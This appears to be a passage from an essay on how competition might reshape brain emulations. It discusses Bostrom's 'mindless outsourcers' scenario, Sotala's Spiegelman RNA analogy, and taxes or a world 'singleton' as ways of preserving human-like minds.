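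Bostrom acknowledges that this might not work. A mathematics module may have to be tailored to a language module, and both to whatever makes decisions, in which case the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. Hanson's view of brains makes this seem likely, at least early on. But John can outsource work without having his mind split into modules. Ordinary software already does arithmetic and writes competent letters, so he could leave both to a program and remain fully conscious. He would be in danger only when programs could also do all the remaining work he was paid for.

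In Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, uploads stay conscious but spend all their time on intense, repetitive work. Humour, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will remain useful. This scenario requires less technology than the Mindless Outsourcers scenario because engineers would only have to weaken inclinations, which is the change Hanson thinks most likely.

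One might hope that ems would go on joking and dancing to show off, as peacocks grow their tails. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt:

- Many displays exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce by copying.
- Auditors might inspect a mind directly, just as lenders now look at bank statements and not at Rolex watches.
- Some displays aren't worth much in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their own wealth.

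Clans would further reduce the need for individual displays, because everyone would already know what a copy of John can do. Hanson expects clans to pay young ems to do impressive things that many older copies can then brag about. If one John climbs a mountain, a billion others can share the credit while they keep working.

### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, illustrates the same worry with an experiment from the 1960s. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA into a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it, then repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. Shorter strands copied faster, so they took over. In Sotala's account, the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations. He thinks technology will free people from constraints in much the same way, for example by letting them merge minds, change their own desires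 or copy only the best workers. He expects whoever discards the most constraints to win.

Sources disagree about how much the RNA shrank. *Viruses and Evolution* gives a fall from 4,217 bases to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* gives 3,300 to 470. Spiegelman's group reported in 1967 that the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length by the 74th transfer, so the 218-base figure probably comes from a smaller RNA in later work. Each transfer moved RNA to a new tube, where the enzyme made many rounds of copies, so there were many more than 74 generations. All three accounts have the RNA losing more than four-fifths of its length.

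The RNA could lose its genes and still be copied because Spiegelman supplied the enzyme. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* emphasises that strands that lost this sequence would not have been copied.

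By analogy, an em should keep whatever its employer is paying for and lose whatever it can get elsewhere. A lawyer clan would keep its ability to judge an argument, because nobody else supplies that. It might lose its curiosity if employers could supply motivation through the reward centre. The analogy therefore fits inclinations quite well, but it fits much less well for the skills that em jobs require, which would include most of what we call intelligence.

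The same process can also add traits. When Spiegelman's group introduced a chemical that interferes with copying, the RNA became more resistant to it within 25 transfers. An em economy full of new and difficult problems might similarly favour minds with more abilities, though not necessarily ones we would value.

In a later experiment, described in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, the RNA carries the gene for the enzyme that copies it and lives in tiny water droplets in oil. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* explains that strands that have lost part of the gene still appear and are copied by enzyme that the complete strands make. These parasites resemble Bostrom's outsourcers. But the complete strands can survive alongside them in droplets, presumably because a droplet containing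 only parasites has no enzyme, so copying stops there.

Em teams that had to solve their own problems might keep a broad range of abilities for the same reason. A single world market in which anyone could rent any skill would be more like Spiegelman's test tube.

### What could coordination prevent?

Unlike RNA, ems could see what was happening and try to stop it. Bostrom doubts they could simply prevent ruthlessly efficient minds from appearing, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He prefers to change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their consciousness and hobbies.

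The necessary tax would depend on how much the tweaks had already raised productivity. If tweaked ems make 2.7 units for every 1 that an unaltered em makes, a government would have to take 63 per cent of their output before the unaltered em could compete. If the tweaks add only 5 per cent, a tax of about 5 per cent is enough. Acting early would therefore require a much lower tax, but the government would have to act before anyone could be sure the tax was necessary.

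A single city that imposed a 63 per cent tax would soon lose its business to cities that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could keep control. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that enforced itself. Sotala expects such efforts to fail, and Hanson observes in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* that global governance has mostly not existed. Bostrom also warns that an oppressive singleton could be permanent, and a government that inspected minds for illegal tweaks would be well equipped to oppress people.

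Individual ems could guard against unwanted changes to their minds without a world government. Bostrom suggests that an upload who wants to change itself could appoint an unaltered copy to judge the result and reverse it if necessary. But an em that reversed a change its rivals had kept would still have to find a way to pay for its hardware while competing with them.

A more modest aim would be to keep some human-like ems in existence, even as a shrinking share of the population. Suppose one city spends 1 per cent of its output on unaltered ems who can do as they please, and its economy grows 1 per cent more slowly as a result. If rival economies double every month, they double 24 times in two years while this city's doubles 23.76 times, leaving it about 15 per cent smaller. On the same assumption, a city that spent 10 per cent would end up 81 per cent smaller. A small population of unaltered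 ems could therefore survive an era this short without any global agreement, provided that nobody seized its property.

Getting anyone to pay for human-like minds might be the harder problem. Bostrom points out that a million people could all want such minds to exist in the distant future while each leaves the expense to the others. Biological humans might be the most willing to pay, since in Hanson's scenario they would be rich and have the strongest reason to want minds like their own to continue.
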